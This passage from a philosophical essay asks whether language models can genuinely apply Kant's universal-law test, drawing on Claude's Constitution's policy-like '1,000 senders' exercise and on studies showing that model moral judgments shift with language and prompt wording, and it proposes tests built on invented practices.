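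*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models, suggests a related exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. It says that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". This is literally true because the same model answers a great many people, whereas Kant's borrower only has to imagine that everyone shares his maxim. Claude also often cannot tell which of these people mean harm.

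In the exercise, however, Claude considers what would happen if it gave everyone the same answer, not whether a maxim could be a law for all agents. The guidance then tells Claude to weigh benefits against harms. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people, and may grant other requests even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little damage. To apply this guidance, Claude needs a view about how bad different harms are. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so Anthropic deliberately supplies some of that moral content.

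### Why good verdicts would not be enough

A model may have absorbed moral content even if its developer did not intend it to. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which people could identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, and takes this to suggest that models can learn moral ideas from large amounts of text without explicit moral training. A model trained on thousands of condemnations of fraud may therefore have learned what verdict people expect on the borrower before it tests his maxim. It could then word the maxim, or select the facts, so that the test gives that verdict, as philosophers can also do without noticing.

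Models' moral judgments also change with things that should not matter to a formal test. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 models and found that their judgments differed substantially between languages. Translating the same maxim and facts should make no difference to a model that applies the universal-law test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews evidence that models' apparent ability to reason from moral principles declines considerably when researchers change the language or the prompt, which suggests that they are partly matching familiar wording. This evidence is indirect, because these studies did not ask the models to universalise maxims, but it gives us a reason not to treat a correct verdict as proof that a model reasoned its way to it.

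We could check whether a model relies only on the form of a maxim by using cases where the universalisability test and ordinary moral opinion disagree. A model that applied only the practical version of the test would condemn the woman who plays tennis while others are at church and permit the man to kill from hatred. A model that gave the sensible answer in both cases would be relying on something besides the form of the maxim.

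Researchers could also invent a practice that appears in no training data, give it a meaningless name, and tell the model how people respond when someone abuses the practice. The model could then rely less on ready-made opinions from its training data. If it reliably identified the self-defeating maxims, this would be good evidence that it can universalise from stated facts. It would still need the universal-law formula, or some other moral premise, to conclude that acting on those maxims is wrong.
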